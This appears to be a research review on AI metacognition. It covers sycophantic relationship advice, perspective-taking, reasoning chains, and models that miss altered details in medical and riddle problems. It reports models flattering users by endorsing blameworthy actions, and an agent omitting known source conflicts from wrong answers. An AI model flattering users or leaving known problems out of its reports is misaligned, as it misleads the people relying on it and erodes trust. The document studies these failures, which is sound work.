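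Scholten and colleagues give a made-up example about military spending. Three collections of text together contain four distinct arguments for raising it and six against. All three collections include the four arguments in favour, while most of the arguments against appear in only one. Counting every appearance gives 12 in favour and 10 against, so a model that learns from frequency would lean towards raising spending, even though there are more distinct arguments against it.

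The experiments on advice and on agents support only a weak version of the theory. Scholten and colleagues write that neural networks lack monitoring and control, but Gemma took account of its source, changing its answer more often when the adviser was more accurate. On BrowseComp, Claude Code flagged a problem in most of the conflict tasks. Both systems then used this information poorly. Gemma gave way to advice that was right only half the time, and Claude Code did not mention the conflicts in its wrong answers. The theory also does not predict that a model will trust an answer more because it is the model's own.

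Scholten and colleagues could reply that their theory is mainly about training, while in these experiments the model read about the source in its prompt. During training, a false claim adjusts the network just as a true one does. A critic could answer that predicting text well requires some attention to its source, since the same sentence would continue differently in a medical journal than on a gossip forum. Training may therefore teach a model a good deal about which sources are reliable, even if the model does not always apply that knowledge when it answers a question.

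Developers also remove many duplicates from training text before a model sees them. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge this but object that the model itself does not correct for the repetition that remains. As evidence, they cite findings that models link "he" with professions such as doctor three to six times as often as "she", a larger gap than in real employment. Simply copying the real employment gap would not exaggerate it, but the exaggeration could have causes other than repetition, such as stereotypes in the text. The theory is also hard to refute because Scholten and colleagues present the symptoms as broad tendencies of language models, not as predictions about any particular model.

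None of the experiments on advice, debates or agents varied how often a model was shown the same claim. A direct test could take a claim to which a model assigns 70% probability and, in separate trials, show the model one opposing report, three copies of that report, or three independent opposing reports, all from sources that are right 60% of the time. The model's confidence in the claim should be about 61% in the first two cases and 41% in the third.

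## Seeing a quarrel from the other side

A user tells a chatbot about a row with her sister and asks who was in the right. The model's verdict cannot be checked against a reference answer. A good adviser would recognise that it has heard only one side of the story, consider how the sister might tell it, and either ask about her or give her interests some weight. Such requests are common. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which nearly half of the respondents under 30 had used AI for relationship advice.

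A model can flatter this user without agreeing with her. If she writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the model replies that she did what was right for her, it contradicts her but still tells her what she hopes to hear. Cheng and colleagues call this social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, viewpoint or self-image.

### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three collections of text. For two of them, GPT-4o read each reply and judged whether it explicitly endorsed what the user had done, explicitly did not endorse it, or took no clear stance. The main measure leaves out the replies without a clear stance:

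endorsement rate = endorsing replies / (endorsing replies + non-endorsing replies)

The third collection came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer was to blame. For these disputes, the models had to give only a verdict.

| Material | People's endorsement rate | Models' average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | about 86% |
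| 2,000 forum disputes in which readers blamed the writer | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| About 6,500 statements describing problematic actions | not measured | 47% |

The figure of 86% assumes that the reported gap of 47% is in percentage points, as it appears to be.

The advice requests are the best evidence of flattery, though the people in this comparison were professional columnists and people who wrote top-rated Reddit comments, who may well be blunter than a friend. The rate also excludes most replies, because the median model took an explicit stance in only 885 replies to the 3,027 requests. When the researchers counted every reply, nearly all the models still endorsed users more often than people did, but two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, were exceptions when only explicit endorsements counted.

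In one of the forum disputes, the writer's group had found no bins in a park and left their rubbish bags hanging from a branch. The top comment told them to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable". This reads like flattery, but a model guessing at random would also score about the 51% average. Readers had blamed the writer in all 2,000 disputes, so any mistake a model made counted as siding with the user. Adding disputes in which readers had cleared the writer would help distinguish flattery from guessing, because a model that flatters users would clear nearly all of those writers too, while one that guesses would clear only half.

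Another way to tell flattery from poor judgment is to give the same model both sides of a quarrel. Suppose two flatmates fall out over the washing-up, and each asks the model in a separate chat whether she was in the wrong. Both give the same facts. A model with a settled view would blame one flatmate and clear the other. A model that guessed at random would clear both about a quarter of the time and blame both about a quarter of the time. A model that flattered users would clear both much more often than it blamed both. This test doesn't need a panel of readers to decide who was right. Real quarrels would complicate it, though, because each flatmate would probably leave out different facts.

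The journal version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *Science*), reports that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. According to The Decoder, even the least sycophantic model far exceeded the human rate. The preprint's tests ran from March to August 2025, and developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

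### What one-sided advice does to the user

The preprint also describes two experiments on how such advice affects people. In the first, 804 participants each read one of four forum disputes and imagined themselves as the writer, whom readers had blamed. They then read either a GPT-4o reply that cleared the writer or a rewritten reply that blamed her. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel from their past with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had told the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

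Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The researchers averaged the last three ratings into a measure of willingness to repair the relationship.

| Difference between flattering and critical advice | Imagined quarrel | Participant's own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
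| How right the participant felt | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 | −0.49 |

These differences do not show how much harm flattery does by itself, because neither experiment had a neutral adviser or a group that got no advice. Part of the gap may come from critical advice making people more willing to apologise. The participants' own quarrels are also hard to interpret because the researchers asked for ambiguous ones, and someone who was treated badly by a friend may be right not to apologise. The first experiment avoids this problem, since readers had blamed the writer in each dispute, but its participants had no relationship at stake and may have been easier to sway. Both experiments measured what people said they should do, not what they did. The *Science* article reports that, across three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model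 again reduced people's willingness to take responsibility and repair the relationship.

In both experiments, participants rated the flattering advice 9% higher in quality than the critical advice and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. They didn't seem to notice that the flattering advice was one-sided. In written comments, 7% of those who got it described the model as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who got critical advice. Developers who train models on users' ratings will therefore tend to reward flattery. A user who wants an outside view could become more convinced of her own and believe that an impartial source had confirmed it.

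### Raising the other side without being asked

Cheng and colleagues also found that, in the live conversations, the flattering version of the model mentioned the other person less often than the critical version did, and was much less likely to discuss why that person might see things differently. The researchers suggest that flattering advice may keep users focused on themselves and so make them less willing to repair the relationship.

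The instructions alone could explain this difference, even if the model doesn't generally neglect other people's viewpoints. A model that has to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified will naturally talk about the person who suffered from it, so the comparison can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary chatbot raises the other side. But both versions were GPT-4o, so the model was evidently able to describe another person's viewpoint, and its instructions affected whether it did so. We would expect this if the weakness were metacognitive, meaning that the model has the skill but doesn't always use it. Its default behaviour may also have been closer to the flattering version's. When GPT-4o and GPT-5 continued the same conversations without these instructions, both endorsed the user about as often as the flattering version did.

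Models have done better when the user is a bystander. Aoyagui, Stemmler and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Perspective(s)*, collected 101 accounts of possible everyday sexism from the internet. They asked 104 people and four models whether each account was sexist and why, without asking them to take anyone's viewpoint. The researchers then recorded whether each answer argued from the viewpoint of the victim, the alleged perpetrator, or the person making the judgment.

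GPT-3 was the most like the human participants. Its answers were simpler, combined fewer viewpoints and often appealed to personal experience, and it sometimes claimed to be a woman. Newer versions of GPT considered several people's viewpoints more often, and GPT-4 tended to be impartial. Llama 3.1 favoured the victim's viewpoint and added unrequested advice on making the situation less offensive. By 2024, when the newest of these models was released, some models could already raise several viewpoints without being asked.

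The two studies used different models and different questions, so they can't establish that models are balanced about strangers' disputes but partial to users in their own. A direct comparison would present the same quarrel to a model twice, once as the user's own and once as one between two people she knows. If the model raised both sides only in the second case, the cause would have to be whether the user was involved in the quarrel.

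### Scoring how wisely someone reasons

Similarly, people tend to reason more wisely about a friend's quarrel than about their own, where they start from their own grievance and know their own motives far better than the other person's. Self-distancing means looking at one's own situation as an outsider would, for instance by imagining what one would tell a friend in the same position. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) cites research indicating that a single self-centred viewpoint can bias reasoning, and that imagining multiple, more distant viewpoints can reduce the bias. Asking someone else for advice can do the same, unless the adviser simply adopts the view of the person asking.

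Psychologists measure such differences by scoring people's answers to problems that have no right answer. In the usual method, as Johnson and colleagues describe it, participants read about a social dilemma, or a choice between options that can't be measured on one scale, and write their thoughts about what should happen next. Raters, who may be experts, then score these reflections on criteria fixed in advance.

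Suppose two people write about the quarrel between Willa's children. One writes that the elder child should apologise because he started it. The other also thinks he should apologise, but notes that she doesn't know what Willa had promised each child, and that the younger one may care more about being treated fairly than about the money. The second reflection would score higher on criteria such as humility and attention to different interests, even though both reach the same conclusion.

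Johnson and colleagues propose testing AI systems this way. The dilemmas would have to be new, because the published ones are probably in the models' training text, and detailed enough to resemble real situations. Some should be problems an AI agent might face, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Human raters would score the reflections, or other models could if their scores agreed.

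As with the humility questionnaire, a model could score well just because of its training, for instance if developers had taught it to add a sentence about the other party's feelings to every reply. A test would therefore need cases where the other party's viewpoint deserves little weight, such as a dispute between a fraudster and his victim. It should also check whether the viewpoints in the model's reflection affect its final advice.

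Whether models can replace human raters depends on what they have to rate. Arun, Vader and colleagues (2025), in *Chrysalis*, used GPT-4o to judge whether messages from 36 computer science students showed intellectual humility. They report that in earlier work by Stavropoulos and colleagues (2024), the model had agreed with human judgment more than 80% of the time. How good this is depends on how often raters would agree by chance, which a measure called Cohen's kappa takes into account:

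κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Arun and colleagues found that, on average, roughly one message in six shows humility. Two raters who assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree 72% of the time, so 80% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.3. If half of the messages in the 2024 study showed humility, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 80% would give a kappa of 0.6.

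Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o's labels on a sample of replies, half of which GPT-4o had labeled as considering the other person's perspective. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 85% of the replies (a kappa of 0.70). One agreed with GPT-4o on 85% and the other on 94%. For this simple yes-or-no question, the model was about as reliable as another person. Judging how well a reflection balances two people's interests is harder, and this result doesn't show that a model can do it.

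Arun and colleagues also found that students showed humility in about 24% of their messages when an AI tutor was teaching them, but in only 10% when they were teaching an AI pupil. All the students taught first, so the order may have affected the result, but it makes sense that people admit uncertainty more readily as learners. A model might likewise score differently as an expert adviser than as a student, so a fair comparison between models would have to give them all the same role.

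### Knowing what someone thinks

An adviser who never mentions the sister's viewpoint may be unable to work it out, or may not have considered it. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to infer what other people believe, feel and intend. Tests normally require a model to infer a particular person's mental state, so they can show that it is able to do this but not that it would do so unprompted.

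*PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) built such a test from 200 discussions on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Each discussion had one reply that changed the poster's mind and one that did not. In the first task, a model read the original post and one of the replies, then predicted the poster's resulting belief, emotion and intent, choosing each from four options. In the second, it had to pick the reply that had changed the poster's mind.

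| | Belief | Emotion | Intent | Persuasive reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% | 59.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, without long reasoning | 80.5% | 41.0% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.0% | 39.8% | 75.0% | 62.0% |
| Three people, average | 70.0% | 60.0% | 72.5% | 60.0% |

The models predicted beliefs and intents well, but emotions much less reliably. The questions may explain some of the difficulty with emotions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had derived the right answers from the writer's next message, and even people who could read that message agreed with one another on the emotion only 70% to 75% of the time. The human scores are a rough guide at best, since each of the three people answered only 40 questions on each kind of mental state and 20 on persuasion, where one answer changed a person's score by five percentage points.

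Inferring someone's state of mind and choosing a suitable reply seem to be partly separate skills. DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost matched Qwen at predicting beliefs and equalled it at predicting intents, but scored 14 points lower at picking the persuasive reply. Length may have helped some models pick the right reply, because the successful replies were 56% longer on average. When Zamani and colleagues removed the discussions with the most extreme length differences, every model's accuracy fell modestly, but their ranking stayed largely the same.

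Even the second task doesn't show whether a model would consider another person's viewpoint unprompted, because the instructions told it to judge how persuasive each reply would be to the writer. Persuasion also doesn't require giving other people's interests due weight. A con artist, for example, can be excellent at predicting what his victim believes and will do next. A model could therefore do well on both tasks and still give the quarrelling user advice that ignores her sister.

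A researcher could ask a model what the sister probably thinks, then start a new chat in which the user describes the same quarrel and asks for advice. If the model described the sister's view well in the first chat but ignored it in the second, that would show it could take her perspective but didn't do so when giving advice.

### Arguments inside a chain of thought

Reasoning models often seem to argue with themselves before they answer. Kim and colleagues propose that this inner argument resembles a conversation among people with different personalities and expertise, which they call a "society of thought", and that it helps to explain why these models reason well. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count four kinds of conversational behaviour in chains of thought:

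- question and answer, where the text poses a question and later answers it;
- perspective shift, a move to a different idea, viewpoint, assumption or approach;
- conflict of perspectives, where the text disagrees with or corrects something it said before;
- reconciliation, where it combines conflicting views into a coherent one.

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, were given 8,262 problems, including mathematics, science and logic. After adjustment for length, the share of reasoning chains with perspective shifts was 21 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1, and the share with reconciliation was 19 points higher. This alone does not show that the behaviour improves the answers, since DeepSeek-R1's training could have produced both the inner argument and the higher accuracy independently.

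Kim and colleagues therefore intervened in a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into thousands of features, each of which tends to be active in a particular kind of text. One feature was active on expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. The researchers strengthened this feature while the model played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. To reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player could use (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

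Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8% and increased all four conversational behaviours. Pushing it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Randomly chosen conversational features improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than randomly chosen features unrelated to conversation.

This is good evidence that the surprise feature affects accuracy, but weaker evidence that an exchange of perspectives does. Most of the gain was specific to this feature, which also made the model check its results about six more times per problem. Someone who says "Oh!" in the middle of a sum has usually noticed a mistake, and checking again may help her whether or not she imagines a second person. In the statistical analysis, checking and similar habits accounted for only part of the gain. The rest is unexplained and may have causes other than an inner conversation.

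Training experiments add some support. Kim and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model for right answers in Countdown and for the correct format, but not for conversational behaviour. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and it questioned and disagreed with itself more often. In another experiment, models first trained on written dialogues improved faster than those first trained on monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps, the Qwen model trained on dialogues had reached about 38% accuracy and the one trained on monologues about 28%. A Llama model trained on dialogues reached 40% after 150 steps, while the one trained on monologues levelled off at around 18%.

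None of this involves taking another person's perspective. By the definition above, a model shifts perspective when it stops adding and tries negative numbers instead, and no one's interests depend on which approach it chooses. A Countdown player can also drop an approach as soon as it fails, whereas Willa has to keep considering both of her children even if one argues better. She needs something more like reconciliation, the behaviour that hardly increased when the Qwen model was trained. Kim and colleagues also tried their method on spotting false political headlines, but that task has right answers too.

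The persuasion test is a small check on whether long reasoning helps a model understand people. With long reasoning switched on, the largest Qwen model's accuracy on emotions rose from 41.0% to 48.8%, while its accuracy on beliefs, intents and persuasive replies fell by 0.5 to 3 points. Zamani and colleagues suggest that long reasoning helps most when the clues are subtle. A model that predicts feelings better doesn't necessarily give them more weight. Researchers can study that more directly with economic games, where a model has to divide money or decide whether to cooperate.

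## Noticing that a familiar problem has been changed

Researchers test context-adaptability, the ability to see what makes a situation like or unlike others, by changing a detail in a well-known problem so that the usual answer no longer fits. A model that gives the usual answer has either missed the change or failed to act on it. A fair test also includes the original problem, because a model that treats every problem as altered would do well on the changed versions but badly on the originals.

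### The surgeon who is the boy's father

In a riddle from the 1970s, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and an ambulance rushes the boy to hospital. The surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy. He's my son!" The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, which many people miss because they picture a surgeon as a man.

In *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (2025), Shelly Soffer and colleagues gave models an altered version of the surgeon riddle. It stated outright that the boy's father was the surgeon, according to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group where some of the researchers work. Some models still answered that the surgeon must be the boy's mother.

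A changed version of the surgeon riddle might read: "A boy is hurt in a car accident. The surgeon, who is the boy's father, says he cannot operate on his own son. Who is the surgeon?" The stock answer to the original is the boy's mother, because the surgeon is one of his parents and his father was in the car. That reasoning no longer applies in the new version, which says that the surgeon is the father. A model that compared the two stories would find the same accident, surgeon and son in both, but would find the father in the car only in the original.

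A model that missed this could still catch the error by putting its answer back into the story. The result would be "the surgeon, who is the boy's father, is the boy's mother", which contradicts itself. Johnson and colleagues also call this kind of outcome monitoring "sanity checking". It works even if the model has never seen the original riddle or doesn't notice the change.

Soffer and colleagues did the same with a standard case in medical ethics, in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. In the altered case, the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal. A model can check for this change by asking who is refusing. Mount Sinai gives no error rates, so we know from its account that models made these mistakes in 2025, but not how often.

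### Exam questions without the expected answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a different change. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". In one question, this replaced "Reassurance". A clinician reviewed the altered questions, and the researchers kept the 68 in which the new option was correct. In March and April 2025, they gave both versions to six models and asked each to reason step by step.

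| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The article's text assigns three of these drops to different models, but the figures here are consistent with the counts in its table. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least.

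Bedi and colleagues take the drops as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning, but the new option also makes the questions harder. To choose "None of the other answers", a test-taker has to reject every alternative, whereas in the original she only has to recognise the best one. Doctors might lose marks too, but none took the test. Another useful control would be to add the option to questions where it is wrong. If a model avoided it there as well, a general reluctance to choose it could explain part of the drop.

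### Cases built to trigger a habit

Habits can also mislead people who know better. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar feature of a problem triggers a habitual method that gets in the way of a better one. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 new multiple-choice questions to trigger it. (They are a different team from the Kim and colleagues who studied arguments inside chains of thought.)

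Some questions combine a familiar cue with a fact that rules out the usual conclusion. Medical texts often mention anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots, alongside bleeding in the brain, so one question describes a patient who takes them but was born without a brain. Other questions put a test result near the usual threshold for treatment, then give a reason that threshold does not apply. In others, the patient's story suggests a diagnosis or treatment but leaves out something the doctor needs to know first. About half of the questions include an option to seek more information.

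Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 (52%), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (both 50%), and o1 (48%). In a case involving an amputated limb, o1 followed the usual advice to recheck a doubtful blood pressure and suggested measuring it on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

Kim and colleagues asked each model every question 15 times, changing only the patient's age by a few days. The best models gave the same answer far more consistently than they gave the right one, so taking the most common answer would not have corrected many of their mistakes. However, the questions have no unaltered versions for comparison, so a wrong answer could also come from missing knowledge or a confusing question. The researchers tried to limit this by having three physicians judge whether a medical graduate could reasonably answer each question.

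Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, solved this problem with 5,383 pairs of cases. They wrote up patients' symptoms as first-person stories, then replaced only the details that distinguished the right diagnosis from its closest rival, so that the rival became correct. They measured how often a model stuck with the old diagnosis:

trap rate = pairs with the original right and the old diagnosis repeated / pairs with the original right

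GPT-5 diagnosed the original case correctly in about 54 of every 100 pairs. In 28 of those 54, it gave the same diagnosis for the altered case. It switched to the correct diagnosis in 16 and gave a different wrong one in 10.

| Model | Original right | Both right | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 11.3% | 46.1% |
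| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |

Chen and colleagues chose cases in which the two diagnoses had been almost equally probable, which may be partly why the models did poorly even on the originals. This choice also makes it harder to defend the models' errors as a reasonable preference for common diseases. Doctors should often have that preference when the signs are ambiguous, but when two diseases start out almost equally likely, the distinguishing details should decide between them. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and found 96% of them sound.

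The researchers also argue that stronger models fall into the traps more easily because they have learned the usual patterns better, but their own results give this little support. They found no meaningful link between a model's size and its resistance to the traps. GPT-5, despite its high trap rate, got both cases right more often than any other model they tested without extra software.

### Whether the effect has shrunk

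All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones. The tests do not show whether 2026 models make the same mistakes less often. Comparing the tests does not show a trend up to 2025 either, because each used different questions and measured a different thing.

Results on a related skill are moderately encouraging. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested whether models ask for the information they need to reach a diagnosis. Later models tended to do better (a correlation of 0.51 between release date and performance), but performance reached a ceiling of 68%. However, a model that asks better questions won't necessarily notice an unexpected detail in the information it already has.

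Anyone who repeats the older tests will need to alter the problems in new ways. Once an altered riddle has been discussed online, it can enter the training text of later models, which may then learn "the surgeon is his father" as a second stock answer. A model could then pass the famous altered version without being any better at noticing changes.

### Three explanations

The stock answer might come from memorised text. A model could also take the change for a typing error and answer the question it thinks the user meant. Or it might produce a habitual answer and fail to check it against the problem. These explanations lead to different predictions:

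| Explanation | If someone warns the model | If it reasons for longer | If the problem is unfamiliar but has the same structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of memorised text | Helps only if the model can work out the answer without the text | Helps on the same condition | The error should disappear |
| Charitable reading | The error should disappear if the warning says that the wording is deliberate | The model should mention the change and explain why it set it aside | The error should disappear, since there is no original to restore |
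| Failure to check | Helps if it makes the model check | Helps if the model uses the extra steps to check | The error should remain wherever a habitual answer is tempting |

Recall and failure to check can both explain the error, since the model may recall the wrong answer and then not check it. The charitable reading is different because it implies that the model did notice the change.

#### Recall of memorised text

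Benchmark contamination means that a test's questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training text. A contaminated model can score well on the original questions by remembering them and then do worse on changed versions. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) looked for signs of contamination in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. They searched the web for 513 of the questions and found substantial overlap in wording, along with the correct answer, for 13.8%.

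A question can be online without a model having learned it, so the researchers also hid one of the wrong options and asked six models to write it out. On average, the models reproduced it word for word 14% of the time. Some wrong options are easy to guess, for example when they belong to a series of numbers, but the result is still reasonable evidence that the models had seen some of the questions.

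Reddy and Karmakar then had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions so that they described the key people or things instead of naming them. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Qwen3-235B lost almost 15 points and GPT-4o lost none. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by subject gives an average drop of 11.5 points for the same experiment. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original questions but 93% on Bedi and colleagues' unaltered questions, which suggests a fault in the marking. Identifying something from a description can also be harder than recognising its name, so reliance on memorised wording may not explain the whole drop.

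Contamination can therefore inflate scores on well-known tests, but it does not explain the other results well. Kim and colleagues wrote new questions, and Chen and colleagues generated new stories, so the models had no earlier copies to memorize. The drops in Bedi and colleagues' test don't quite fit either, because a model that had memorized "Reassurance" as the right answer would find it missing from the list, which should point it towards "None of the other answers". Many of the errors seem to come from a general habit, such as associating anticoagulants with bleeding, more than from memorizing a particular text.

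#### A charitable reading

A helpful assistant often has to work out what a user meant despite a typing error, and someone who types the surgeon riddle with "father" where "mother" belongs may well want the classic answer. A typing error is a much less plausible explanation for the transfusion case, since nobody writes by accident that the parents have already consented. It does not fit the exam questions either, where "None of the other answers" is an ordinary option.

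Chen and colleagues' results are stronger evidence against the idea that models notice the change and correct it as a mistake. Their altered stories do not resemble any famous original, so a model has nothing to correct them to. In over 35% of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning never mentioned the decisive symptoms. If a model had noticed and corrected an apparent mistake, its chain of thought would probably mention this at least sometimes, though it may leave it out.

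Suspecting a typing error would not fully excuse the riddle answer, because the assistant could mention its suspicion and answer both versions. If it answers a different question without telling the user, she can't correct the misunderstanding.

#### Failure to check

This explanation fits both the errors on unfamiliar problems and an informal trial in Scientific American's *You Can Probably Beat ChatGPT at These Math Brainteasers. Here’s Why*. The writer gave ChatGPT a puzzle about two missiles in which their starting distance was irrelevant. ChatGPT kept its wrong solution when he told it to respond like a mathematics professor and when he said the solution was incorrect. It found the right answer only when he pointed out what it had missed, that the distance was a red herring. When he turned the missiles into boats and changed the numbers, ChatGPT made the mistake again. The trial used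 only one puzzle and an older version of ChatGPT.

The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. When Bedi and colleagues removed the right option, the reasoning models lost much less accuracy than the others. All six models wrote out their steps, so the advantage seems to come from how developers trained the reasoning models, or from other differences between the two groups. On Kim and colleagues' questions, however, DeepSeek-R1 scored only two points higher than its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, and it had a mid-range trap rate in *MedEinst*. One possible reason is that the exam questions make checking easy. A model that has worked out the right treatment only has to look for it in the list, whereas in a clinical story it has to recognise which of many details contradicts its diagnosis.

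Chen and colleagues' breakdown of GPT-5's errors suggests that checking fails at more than one stage. GPT-5 overlooked the decisive symptoms in about 35% of its errors, mentioned them without analysing them enough in 43%, and explained them away to keep the original diagnosis in 22%. (The paper describes the last two figures as shares of the cases in which GPT-5 acknowledged the symptoms, but all three add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of all its errors.) Overlooking a symptom is a failure of monitoring, while noticing one and explaining it away is closer to a failure of control.

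The models also seem to recognise the right diagnosis when asked about it directly. To decide which altered cases to include, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether each case supported the new diagnosis, and kept it only if at least two agreed. Yet when these three models had to make the diagnosis themselves, they solved only about a quarter of the altered cases whose originals they had got right. This pattern fits a metacognitive weakness, but agreeing with a suggested diagnosis is also easier than choosing one from 49 diseases, and a model may agree simply because someone suggested it.

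Adding a check helps only modestly, which suggests that failing to check is not the whole problem. Chen and colleagues built software that, before a model settles on a diagnosis, makes it list the patient's symptoms, look up signs that distinguish the candidate diagnoses, and count missing signs against each one. With this software, Qwen3-32B solved 36% of the altered cases whose originals it had got right, up from 29%. Some of the gain may come from the medical literature it consulted rather than from the checking.

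*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) gives a less hopeful explanation. It found that models failed at four kinds of clinical inference even when they had the relevant knowledge, and it attributes these failures to how the models represent information. If that is right, telling a model to check its answer would often fail because the check would depend on the same faulty reasoning. The clinical cases test this explanation better than the surgeon riddle does, since spotting the riddle's contradiction takes hardly any reasoning. Adding a check to the clinical cases helped only a little, which is at least compatible with the explanation.

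### Whether people fail in the same way

People miss altered details too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. Abraham Luchins described the Einstellung effect in people in 1942. In both people and models, something familiar prompts an answer that the rest of the problem rules out, sometimes even when they know the relevant fact.

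*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* found that OpenAI's earlier models developed intuitive errors like those people make, but that these errors disappeared in ChatGPT. Psychologists often attribute such errors to fast, automatic thinking ("system 1") that slower, deliberate thinking ("system 2") fails to correct. The later failures on altered problems suggest that models could avoid the classic mistakes without being good at noticing changes in general.

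Kim and colleagues' results allow a closer comparison because physicians answered the same questions. At least three of the five physicians were wrong on 20 of the 100 questions. The physicians averaged 36% on those 20 and 73% on the rest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% on the 20, and its overall score implies about 52% on the other 80. The questions that were hard for the physicians were therefore about as hard as the other questions for the model, which suggests that the model and the physicians often made different mistakes.

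Some of the contrast arises because the researchers chose the 20 questions based on the physicians' errors, and with so few questions, the model's true score on them could be anywhere from 32% to 70%. The physicians also had only two hours for all 100 questions, or 72 seconds each, so some of their errors may have come from haste. A model can't skip a line as a hurried reader can, though a detail it has processed may still have little influence on its answer. A physician also seems unlikely to propose a blood-pressure cuff for the forehead.

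*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* reports that models failed to seek information in much the same ways as human novices. A possible explanation is that both learn mostly from complete cases, in which someone has already gathered the relevant facts. A medical student who has only read finished case reports gets little practice in deciding what to ask.

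If doctors and models do make different mistakes, each could catch some of the other's. Of the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on nine and reliably wrong on only eight. On the nine it got right, its explanations followed stated facts that most of the physicians had overlooked. But a doctor and a model would benefit from working together only if they could tell which of them was right when they disagreed.

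## Choosing how long and in what way to reason

A model that rechecked every answer would catch more altered details but also spend time and money on answers that were already right. Metareasoning is reasoning about how to reason, including which method to use and when to stop. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) traces the formal theory to Russell and Wefald's 1991 work on artificial intelligence. Psychologists, including Lieder and Griffiths (2017), later used it to explain how people ration mental effort.

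### What further thought is worth

In this theory, the value of a piece of thinking is the expected worth of the decision after it, minus the worth of the best decision available now, minus the cost of the thinking:

VOC(c, b) = E[max E(U(a′) | b′)] − max E(U(a) | b) − cost(c)

VOC stands for "value of computation". c is the piece of thinking, b is what the agent believes now, b′ is what it would believe afterwards, and U(a) is the worth of action a. Each "max" picks the best action given those beliefs. The outer E averages over the beliefs the agent might end up with, since it can't know in advance what the thinking will reveal. The agent should keep thinking as long as some piece of thinking has a positive value, and otherwise stop and act.

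Suppose a right answer earns 100 points, a wrong one earns nothing, and rechecking loses 2 points. If rechecking raises the chance of being right from 80% to 86%, it gains 86 − 80 − 2 = 4 points on average, so it is worthwhile. If it raises the chance from 98% to 98.5%, the average change is 98.5 − 98 − 2 = −1.5 points, so the model should answer at once. Choosing well requires good monitoring, because an overconfident model that puts its chance at 98% when it is really 80% would skip a recheck that gains 4 points on average.

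Thinking is worthwhile only if it can change what the agent does. In the first case, the model might recheck 100 answers, correct eight wrong ones and make two right ones wrong, which gives the gain of six. A recheck that could never change an answer would have a value of −2.

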